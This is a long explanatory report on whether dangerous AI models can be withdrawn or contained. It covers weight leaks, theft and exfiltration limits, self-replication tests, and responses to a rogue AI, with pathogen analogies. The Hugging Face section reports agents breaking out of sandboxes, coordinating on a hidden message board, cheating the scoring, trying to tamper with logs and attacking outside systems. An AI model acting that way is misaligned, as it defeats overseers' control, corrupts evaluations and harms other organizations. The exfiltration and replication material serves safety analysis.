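Because developers cannot recall an open-weight model, researchers have tried to make models less dangerous before release. The usual method is to train the finished model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can reverse this by training the model a little further on examples of complying with such requests. The UK AI Security Institute says current methods for preventing this tampering fail after dozens of examples and a few minutes of training. Casper and colleagues note that people have published thousands of language models altered to disable their safeguards.

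Refusal training is fragile, apparently because it leaves the underlying knowledge in place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from learning that knowledge in the first place. They made a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on biology that could have dangerous uses, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the keywords. About 8 percent did. The strictest version of their filter removed them all. For the last stage of training, a milder version used a small AI classifier to check the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

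The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They then gave the models a multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. One sample question is about mutations that appeared when H5N1 began to spread through the air between mammals, the subject of the 2012 experiments. The unfiltered model answered about half the questions correctly, while guessing would get 25 percent right. The filtered models did much worse on this subject but about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

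O'Brien and colleagues imitated an attacker by training the filtered models further on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. Their resistance was more than ten times that of safeguards other researchers had added to finished models.

Three hundred million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the original training data. An attacker with more money could keep training for longer, though collecting enough suitable text might be harder than paying for the computers. Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make this slow and expensive. The models tested were small, and the test measured textbook knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

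Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information given to them. If a user pastes in a scientific paper or connects the model to a search engine, a filtered model can read the paper and answer questions about it. The published H5N1 papers could be used this way. O'Brien and colleagues got some protection by adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. But none of their safeguards withstood an attack that combined further training with information supplied this way.

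Filtering training data has had mixed results elsewhere. Casper and colleagues cite a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective, possibly because of how the testers carried it out. They think filtering works best when a developer can leave out a whole scientific field. It seems to do little against general tendencies such as abusive language, and it may not suit computer security, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. In their 2026 update of the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues still call filtering the hardest safeguard to remove after release, but they add that nobody can rely on prevention alone once weights are public.

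A developer can also test how dangerous a model becomes when someone removes its protections. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it for harmful uses and reported that they stayed below the level it classifies as high capability. Questioning only the finished model would not have shown how dangerous an attacker could make it through further training.

Staged release postpones the irreversible step of publishing the weights. The developer first offers the model on its own servers, perhaps only to selected users, and watches for problems. If it discovers a dangerous capability during this period, it can still withdraw the model. The approach depends on good testing, because any fault discovered after the weights are public is permanent.

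### Weights that run only on approved hardware

A more ambitious idea is to encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can read them. The manufacturer would build a secret key into each chip. The chip would decrypt the weights inside protected memory, where the computer's owner could not copy them. Anyone could download the file, but it would be useless on other hardware. The developer could also require each chip to request new permission every month. It could then recall the model by refusing to renew permission, which would disable the copies on other people's machines.

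Some AI chips can already run models in protected memory, but no major developer seems to have published weights under such a system. Its main weakness is that the protection has to hold on every chip, because an attacker who extracts the weights from just one can publish an unprotected copy for everyone. Film studios had this problem with DVDs, which they encrypted so that only licensed players could play them. In 1999 programmers published software that removed the encryption, and the studios could not change the discs they had already sold. An attacker who owns an AI chip would similarly have physical possession of it and as much time as the attack requires.

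The lock would also take away much of what people want from open weights. Researchers could not freely examine or modify the model, and users would depend on the chip's manufacturer as well as the developer. If the developer went bankrupt and stopped renewing permissions, every copy would stop working. In practice, using the model would be much like renting a hosted model that runs in the customer's own building.

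### The case for access that nobody can revoke

Defenders of open release see the impossibility of recall as partly a benefit, because the power to recall dangerous models could also be used to withdraw useful ones. A hospital that relied on GPT-4o in ChatGPT or on Fable 5 could have lost access without warning. A hospital that had downloaded an open-weight model would have kept it, and could also have run it without sending patients' records to another company.

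Lasting access also lets researchers repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Casper and colleagues, who worry about the risks, acknowledge that DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 allowed independent safety research on a system close to the most advanced ones. Open weights also let people adapt a model to languages that its developer had no commercial reason to support. Bengio and colleagues point out that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most of the world could not do this work if it had to train a model from scratch.

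Some supporters of openness add that it improves security because more people can look for flaws. Zhang doubts this, at least for computer attacks. An attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to protect against all of them, and early surveys of experts suggest that attackers may have the advantage in the short term. The argument also depends on people being able to fix the flaws they find, but with an open-weight model they can fix only their own copies.

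Defenders also argue that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that from existing models and other technologies. For example, Microsoft's researchers built the largest version of WizardLM-2 from Mixtral 8x22B, which anyone could already download. A person who wanted a powerful model without Microsoft's safety testing could use Mixtral instead, so the re-uploads of WizardLM-2 probably added little risk.

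The comparison is harder for more capable models. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, did about as well. This suggests that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download, but Zhang writes that OpenAI still concluded its release could add new biological capabilities.

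Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions to risk can accumulate. Suppose each of ten releases raises the risk by 5 percent over the level before it. Every developer can truthfully say its own model made little difference, but the total risk has risen by about 63 percent. Because nobody can recall the earlier models, each release also permanently raises the baseline for judging the next one. Developers could limit this effect by measuring risk against a fixed starting point as well as against the latest model.

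The disagreement is partly about who bears the risk. Irrevocable access mostly protects users, while the victims of a biological or computer attack may never have used the model. This hardly matters for models with no serious dangerous abilities, and the case for openness there is strong. The need for a dependable alternative is a weaker reason to publish the weights of a model that could help cause a catastrophe. A hospital needs some capable model that nobody can take away, but many are already available, so it does not need the most dangerous one.

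## Can a stolen, leaked or self-copying model be stopped?

A developer can lose control of a model's weights without deciding to publish them. Someone with permission to use the weights may leak them, a thief may copy them, or the model may send a copy to another computer. Once a copy is public, the developer is in the same position as if it had published the weights. A copy that one thief keeps private is easier to stop in principle, because there is a particular machine to find. There is no public evidence that a model has ever escaped from its developer by copying itself, but models have become much better at the skills they would need to do so.

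### The LLaMA leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a license that barred commercial use. About a week later, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the weights through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system.

BitTorrent has no central server from which a company can have a file removed. Everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so the file becomes easier to get as more people download it. Meta sent takedown requests to sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where people had posted copies of its leaked model or tools for downloading it. The sites could remove those pages, but people could still share the model through BitTorrent.

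Within about a week of the LLaMA leak, a programmer had published software that ran the smaller models on an ordinary laptop. That July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and allowed most commercial uses, so it had little reason to keep pursuing copies of the first. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organization RAND (2024) calls such a model "irreversibly leaked". It counts one certain case, and arguably a second, among the most capable models of their time.

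The second was a model that the French company Mistral had shared for early access. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers posted a compressed version of it on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and suggested on the download page that the poster might credit the company, rather than demanding that Hugging Face remove the file.

Both models apparently leaked through people who were allowed to have them. This is a general weakness of limited release, because the developer depends on its least careful recipient. If each recipient independently has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with 20 recipients and more than 99 percent with 1,000. For this reason, some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that a developer cannot keep weights secure without cutting access to a few dozen people at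 most. Others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or impractical.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Someone who steals a finished model avoids nearly all the cost of making it. RAND cites a reported $78 million to train GPT-4, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to generate a thousand tokens once somebody has the weights.

The main physical obstacle to copying a model elsewhere is the size of its file. A one-terabyte file is 8 trillion bits, so a connection of 1 gigabit per second, which is common in offices, could send it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the developer let only 10 gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold the weights, the same transfer would take 100 days.

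| Speed of outgoing data | 1 terabyte | Same model compressed to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 gigabytes per day | 100 days | 25 days |
| 1 gigabyte per day | 1,000 days | 250 days |

A slow transfer helps mainly by giving the defenders time to notice the theft. If they have a 5 percent chance of detecting it each day, a thief who needs 100 days has about a 0.6 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, while one who needs 25 days has about a 28 percent chance. Compression shortens the transfer, which weakens this defense considerably, and Barnett cites Brown and colleagues (2026) on how aggressive compression makes weight theft easier. RAND expected models to keep growing, which would help the defenders.

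The experts RAND consulted had a heated debate about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and hardly disturb legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

Both sides have a point. Suppose a hosted model writes 1,000 words a day for each of 100 million users, which is about 600 gigabytes a day at six bytes a word. A limit of 10 gigabytes a day for the whole service would shut most users out, while a limit high enough for all the answers would let a terabyte of weights out in less than two days. But if 1,000 separate groups of machines share the work, each needs to send only 0.6 gigabytes a day, and a thief using one group's entire allowance would need more than four years to take the weights. The theft would take less time if the thief controlled many groups at once, and research systems that regularly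 move large files are harder to restrict than a service that sends out text.

Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a drive. A developer also has to control who can enter, what they can bring and which machines can write data to portable devices.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from leading AI companies. They identified 38 ways to attack model weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing an employee, and grouped attackers by their resources. They defined five security levels (SLs) by the kind of attacker a system could probably stop.

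| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor authentication, records of access |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees and industrial spies | Access through software that hinders copying, two independent layers of security |
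| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each security level (SL) includes the measures of the levels below it. These measures have to cover every kind of attack, because excellent software security does not help if an employee keeps a second, less secure copy of the model. SL4 addresses operations that leading states can carry out more than 100 times a year, while SL5 addresses the handful they give the highest priority.

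In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. An isolated network protects a stored file well, but a company that sells access to a model has to connect the model to customers. RAND called for more research on hardware that could run a model for outside users without exposing its weights.

The higher levels are informed guesses. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. This is hard to settle by experiment because the most capable attackers do not disclose their successes.

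Developers disclose little about their current security levels. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker says these levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and offers only a personal estimate. Companies do sometimes say which attackers they aim to stop. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said it aimed to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but not the most sophisticated state attackers or insiders. That target is roughly RAND's SL3. Anthropic's more than 100 measures included preliminary limits on outgoing data. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND levels for models with certain dangerous abilities, but this doesn't show that the company has reached them. As of early December 2026, no leading developer seems to have claimed publicly that it could withstand a top-priority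 attack by a major government.

Protecting the weights also does not protect the knowledge used to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on an important technique in a short conversation, which no limit on outgoing data would prevent.

### One private copy or many public ones

Some thefts of AI models and trade secrets have become public, but as of early December 2026 none seems to have involved a leading developer's most capable weights. In October 2022 intruders broke into the systems of NovelAI, which sold AI-generated stories and pictures, and its image models soon appeared on file-sharing networks. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI technology to a personal account, starting in 2022. Those files were mainly about chips and data centers, not weights,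 but the case shows how long an insider can keep copying.

The lack of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Theft of a model's weights is also harder to notice than theft of a physical prototype, because the company still has the weights after they are copied.

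If investigators discover a theft, their chances of containing the model depend heavily on what the thief does next. If the thief keeps one copy on one server, the police could seize the server, or a company that rents out AI chips could close the thief's account. The thief may also keep the copy secret, which would help contain it, because a model loses most of its resale value once everyone can have it for free. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop further spread if only a limited group has the weights.

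If police seized a server holding stolen weights, they could not be sure they had the only copy, because their main evidence would be the thief's word and the server's records. The thief may also threaten to publish the weights unless the developer pays. A developer that paid would have no way to check that the thief had deleted the weights as promised.

Police could not realistically seize a model stolen by a foreign government, which would keep it on its own computers, out of their reach. The weights could never be recalled. Yet such a theft might resemble a pandemic less than a public leak would, because a government that stole a model to gain an advantage over its rivals would have reason to guard it, so the number of people able to misuse it could remain small. The danger would then depend on that government's intentions and on whether it could protect the weights better than the developer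 had.

A public posting removes any such limit. Once thousands of strangers have the file, even convicting the original thief would not make the model less available.

### What tests show about self-copying

To escape by copying itself, a model would have to get its weights out of the developer's systems, obtain a computer able to run them, start the copy and keep it running. Researchers call this self-replication or autonomous replication. Older computer worms also spread by copying themselves, but they are small programs that run on almost any machine. A leading AI model may take up a terabyte and need several expensive chips, which greatly reduces the number of computers it could copy itself to.

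In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that each test one step in self-copying. The tasks fall into 20 groups and cover how to obtain money and computing power, copy weights out of a system, set up the copy and keep it running. An AI agent (a model that works through a job by itself, using software tools) attempted each task. The institute simulated some of the services involved, since it could not let a model defraud a real bank or attack a real company.

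The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, its chance exceeded 50 percent in nine groups. The models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy weights out of systems with simple protections. They struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and other companies use, and to set up copies that would keep running for long.

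Scoring a model by the best of ten attempts overstates how reliably it succeeds. A model that succeeds at least once in ten tries half the time succeeds in only about 7 percent of single tries, if the tries are independent. Outside a test, a failed attempt might alert someone. The steps also have to succeed one after another, so if each of four steps has a 50 percent chance even with ten tries, the whole escape has about a 6 percent chance. But a developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once, and only one has to succeed.

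In December 2025, the institute reported that two of the most advanced models it had tested scored above 60 percent in its replication tests, compared with about 5 percent for models from 2023. It had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously, and it thought an attempt would be unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions. That judgment was about the models of 2025, and those of late 2026 are considerably more capable.

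An escaped model would also have to keep making copies after the first one. As with a virus, the number of running copies falls if each one sets up, on average, fewer than one new working copy before somebody shuts it down. Cloud companies can lower that average by checking who their customers are and closing suspicious accounts. But copies could also stay inactive on a disk until conditions improve, or share ways to avoid detection.

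Barnett notes that some self-spreading models might become widespread without being able to do much harm. But he considers the release of a dangerous one almost impossible to reverse.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The closest thing to a real test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several models, running with reduced safeguards, could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet.

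The agents found ways to communicate, exploited weaknesses in the systems they shared and got onto the internet. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also accessed other organizations' environments.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings. In a summary published a day later, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board between July 7 and 13. Within four hours they had developed a universal way to cheat on the test. They then worked for days on getting the scoring program to accept their cheating, and tried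 to tamper with logs. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents seem to have been trying to get a better score rather than to escape. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's account, reported that they were searching the company's datasets for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

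As far as the public accounts show, the models kept running on OpenAI's machines throughout, and no weights were reported to have left the company. OpenAI could therefore stop them like any hosted model, by shutting down the work on its own computers, without having to search for copies elsewhere. But the outside investigation might not have found a hidden transfer. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at the events of July 7 to 13, and that they focused on how the agents had collaborated. OpenAI separately worked with the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done in its network, according to OpenAI (2026).

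OpenAI was slow to realize that it had anything to stop. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not conclude until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

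OpenAI discovered the attack seven days after it ended. In that time, a connection of 1 gigabit per second could have carried a one-terabyte model out about 75 times, while a limit of 10 gigabytes a day would have let out only 7 percent of it. The incident shows that models can get through a developer's barriers to the internet, which is one of the steps a self-copying model would have to complete. It does not show whether OpenAI could have stopped a model that was trying to take its weights elsewhere, because these agents did not need to.

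OpenAI had time to prevent the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behavior behind it had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier, and Axios reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* finds that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe, but they were not in place for this test. An unreleased model may therefore be supervised less closely than the version customers eventually get, even though its developer knows less about it.

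OpenAI promised tighter control of network access, better monitoring of the models' reasoning and a more centralized response to incidents. These measures should help, but researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The September escape onto the internet suggests that they are right, but OpenAI's monitoring caught it after 15 minutes, which suggests that faster detection is possible.

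### Stopping a model that runs outside anyone's control

If a self-copying model escaped, governments would first have to work out what they were dealing with. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants found they needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could decide on an international response. Hugging Face faced the same uncertainty on a small scale when it detected the July intrusion before anyone had traced it to OpenAI.

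When the authorities know which data center a model is using, they can cut the center's network connection or power. A model with copies running in many countries is harder to stop. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic responses to such a model, assuming that it threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government. The three were chosen because the United States might be able to carry them out quickly and alone, and because they could have worldwide effects.

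One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, which would send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics and power lines. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the earth's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, because walls and surge protectors weaken the pulse, and large data centers, the main targets, may be among the better-shielded buildings.

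The plan would do enormous harm to people even if it worked. Hospitals, water systems and communications depend on the same electricity, and the survivors might need their own computers to deal with any remaining copies. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the plan may not be a viable option.

Another response is to shut down the internet so that the model cannot spread or coordinate its copies. The internet cannot be shut down from one place, because its traffic depends on large network companies in many countries, and the US government would have to control nearly all of them at once. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks more vulnerable, because only 12 organizations run its central servers and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But even if those servers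 were shut down, most lookups would keep working for about a day, because many other computers keep temporary copies of the records. A capable model could also avoid the system by using the numerical addresses directly.

Physically disconnecting the network would be more reliable, but it has more than 1,000 exchange points, where network companies link their systems, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt a large majority of traffic. The rest could still travel over private cables and satellites. Banks, emergency services and factories would lose connections they rely on. Even a complete shutdown would leave all existing copies running, and people would have to organize the search for them without the internet.

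The last response is to send other AI systems after the rogue model. One type would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the model needs. Another would find the model's copies and delete them. If this worked, it would do less damage than the other options, and a government could run its systems in whole data centers while the rogue model was limited to whatever computers it could get access to. But nobody has built such a system. A tightly restricted one might not be able to keep up with the rogue model, and one with enough freedom to keep up might also escape its designers' control, leaving two self-spreading systems to stop.

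Vermeer suggests that governments might combine these measures, for example by using hunting programs first and then cutting connections to keep the model from coming back, but he doubts that this would be enough. He did not study local measures but expects them to matter a great deal. If governments and companies agreed in advance on whom to call and which systems to disconnect, many of them could act at the same time in their own territory, without any country having to damage infrastructure worldwide. Such agreements would be most useful in the first hours, while there were few copies and the owners of the machines holding them could be reached.

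## Does destroying every copy remove the danger?

If governments found and deleted every copy of an escaped AI model, another developer could still train one with the same abilities. Deletion also wouldn't repair any damage the first model had done. The same is true of destroying every sample of a dangerous virus. The benefit of destroying every copy therefore depends on how hard the hazard is to make again and how much of the harm can be repaired.

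### The influenza virus that scientists rebuilt

Scientists recreated the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic after every copy of it was gone. The virus killed as many as 50 million people, according to CDC's *Reconstruction of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic Virus*, and the original strain then disappeared. No laboratory had kept it, because nobody isolated a human influenza virus until the 1930s. But fragments of its genetic material survived in preserved tissue from some of the people it killed. Researchers worked out the complete genetic sequence from these fragments, and in 2005 scientists at the CDC and elsewhere announced that they had used the sequence to make live virus.

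Jordan reports in *Ask a CDC Scientist* that the CDC let only one person, the microbiologist Terrence Tumpey, work on the rebuilt virus, and that he did so alone after normal hours. According to CIDRAP News' *Scientists recreate 1918 flu virus, see parallels with H5N1* (2005), the agency defended the project as preparation for the next pandemic, and supporters thought this benefit justified both re-creating the virus and publishing the results.

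These precautions did not cover the genetic sequence, which anyone could read. The inventor Ray Kurzweil called for its immediate removal from the web to keep it from terrorists, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'*. The sequence stayed public, and removing it would not have erased the copies people had already saved. Destroying the CDC's 1918 virus would not make the virus permanently extinct either, because someone could rebuild it from a saved sequence.

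### The dispute over the last smallpox stocks

Governments have argued for decades about whether to destroy variola, the virus that causes smallpox. After eradication, the declared stocks ended up in two laboratories, at the CDC in Atlanta and at a state research center in Koltsovo, Russia. The WHO planned to dispose of them in 1993, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*. The World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states vote, endorsed destruction in 1996, 1999 and 2011 but never set a date that it kept. In 2011 the United States wanted to wait another five years, while Iran led a group of countries that wanted the virus destroyed. After two days of heated debate, the Assembly put off the decision for three years, KFF reports.

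Lane (2011), in *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major*, argued for destroying the official stocks of smallpox virus. Lane thought scientists had largely completed the WHO-approved research. As long as the United States and Russia kept the virus, other states could use that to justify biological weapons of their own. Once the official stocks were gone, everyone would know that any new case of smallpox was deliberate. Destroying them would also rule out an accident like the 1978 one in Birmingham at either country's laboratory.

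A discovery in 2014 weakened the claim that any new case would have to be deliberate. That June, workers at a US government facility found 16 forgotten vials, decades old, that they suspected contained variola. Six did, and the virus in all six was still viable, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). One of the strains was previously unknown. Staff destroyed the vials while WHO representatives watched, but nobody knows how many others remain in old freezers, and a new case could come from one of those even after an official destruction.

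Supporters of keeping the virus say that researchers still need it to prepare for an outbreak. *Action Needed to Improve U.S. Smallpox Readiness and Diagnostics, Vaccines, and Therapeutics* (Lowry, 2024) summarizes a National Academies report that called live variola essential for finding better drugs and for checking that vaccines, treatments and tests work against it. In 2018, most members of the WHO's advisory committee thought that drug research still required live virus, but that developing safer vaccines did not, beyond the studies already under way. Members disagreed about diagnostic tests. US regulators had approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, that July, and the committee wanted another that worked differently.

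The committee's reasons would no longer apply once a second drug and good tests existed, but the National Academies' reasons might apply indefinitely, because researchers can always look for better treatments.

### How synthetic horsepox changed the argument

By then scientists had begun to make viruses from their published genetic sequences, including poliovirus in 2002 and later the 1918 influenza virus. In 2015 an independent group advising the WHO concluded that the risk of smallpox returning had increased. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2016), the group expected that re-creating variola would become easier and cheaper, and might become possible in small laboratories without adequate precautions.

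In a January 2018 paper, researchers at the University of Alberta described how they had used synthetic DNA to make horsepox virus, which is related to the smallpox virus but does not infect people. Many scientists had considered it infeasible to make viruses of that family this way, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that the main danger was the published information, which could help people anywhere make smallpox, rather than an accident in the Alberta laboratory. The researchers who synthesized horsepox there hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, but Inglesby pointed out that the CDC would have shared a natural horsepox strain with them. They also said the experiment was useful because it proved that such a synthesis was possible. Inglesby rejected this reason because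 it would justify creating almost any new pandemic risk to show that the risk existed.

Two of the Alberta researchers, Noyce and Evans, answered their critics in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018). They argued that talented scientists did not need their paper as a blueprint, because earlier publications already contained the relevant knowledge. They also said the work still required advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. These two claims are consistent only if the main obstacle is practical skill, which a paper cannot easily convey. In *Synthetic viruses*, Thiel (2018) agreed that the publication had not greatly changed the likelihood of smallpox returning. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, however, judges that many molecular biologists could carry out the procedure.

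Some experts think destroying the smallpox stocks is pointless because scientists could make the virus again. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* makes this argument and adds that forgotten vials may exist. But the possibility of synthesis also weakens the case for keeping the stocks, since governments that later needed live virus for research could authorize a laboratory to re-create it. Destruction would also still remove two places from which the virus could escape or be stolen.

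The WHO's committee came to a consensus in favor of keeping the virus, and the Assembly endorsed this in 2024, with another review due by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. WHO inspectors visited the Atlanta laboratory in April and May 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction.

The WHO also tries to control the DNA needed to turn a published sequence into a live virus. Its rules prohibit attempts to make variola from DNA, and no laboratory except the two official ones may hold more than 20 percent of the virus's genome. In January 2014 South Africa destroyed its stored variola DNA fragments in front of witnesses. Companies that sell synthetic DNA check whether orders resemble dangerous pathogens. These measures make it harder to re-create the virus, but they depend on laboratories and companies following them.

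Noyce and Evans concluded that "no disease-causing organism can forever be eradicated" and urged governments to keep preparing for diseases that seem extinct. According to the WHO, the world had an estimated 600 to 700 million doses of smallpox vaccine in 2019, enough for fewer than one person in ten. Health workers could still do a lot with those doses if they found cases early and vaccinated mainly the patients' contacts, as they did during eradication.

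### Keeping dangerous data off the internet

Since nobody can recall a published sequence, some researchers want to control the most dangerous new data before publication. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, mainly because they worry that people could use such data to train AI models that design pathogens. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 4 covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural strains do. New results from experiments like those on H5N1 in 2012 would probably belong in Level 4.

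Researchers could still use the most sensitive data, but only inside a secure computing system. They would run their programs there, and reviewers would check the results before they left the system. If someone trained an AI model there on highly hazardous data, its weights would have to stay inside too. Otherwise someone could publish the model and reveal much of what the restrictions were meant to protect.

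Some early evidence suggests that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. When some of the researchers behind the proposal trained it further on sequences from human viruses, its predictions improved. Leaving data out therefore offers limited protection if other people can get the data elsewhere, a problem Axios also describes.

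Bloomfield and colleagues assume that AI models need laboratory measurements of what particular viruses do to gain the most dangerous abilities. They admit, though, that some models already predict how well a virus will survive and spread from sequences alone. If larger models can do this reliably, restricting new measurements will achieve less, because many sequences are already public. Restrictions could also slow vaccine research, so Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Their plan cannot restrict the 1918 sequence or the H5N1 papers, which have already been published.

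### How soon others match a deleted model

AI developers face the same problem sooner, because their competitors are already trying to build equally capable models. A company that deletes every copy of its best model still has the training data, software and engineers it used to make it, so it could repeat the training if it had enough chips. Even if it also destroyed the data and software, its competitors would still have theirs.

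The research organization Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, anyone will be able to download a model about as capable as today's leader within roughly four months, and nobody will be able to recall it. Rival companies with closed models may catch up sooner. But this estimate is for general ability. Other developers might take longer to match a model that is unusually good at one dangerous task, or might already have matched it without noticing.

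Re-creating an equally good model also takes less computing power over time as researchers find better ways to train models. Barnett cites estimates that this algorithmic progress reduces the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the computing needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, it reaches 1/*N* of the original amount after log *N* / log *r* years.

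| Computing needed, compared with the original | If it falls threefold a year | If it falls sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 2.1 years | 0.6 years |
| One-hundredth | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| One-thousandth | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |

Suppose training a model originally takes 50,000 chips. On these figures, a developer with 500 chips could train an equally capable model in the same amount of time one to four years later. Better chips would shorten that wait. The estimates differ too much to give a reliable date, and the trend may not continue. But even on the slowest estimate, many more organizations could train such a model within a few years.

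Barnett classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since people cannot forget a better training method once it is widely known. He thinks governments that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would have to restrict some research as well as large training runs. It would help that a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, most of the computing power is in relatively few large data centers, and relatively few researchers can push the field forward. If governments stopped other developers from training a replacement, deleting a model could have a much longer effect.

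### How distillation carries abilities out

Another developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights or knowing how its makers trained it. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions or tasks, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it with the access any paying customer has.

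In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could reach, so a single account might not look suspicious. However, Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges does not show how much their models improved as a result.

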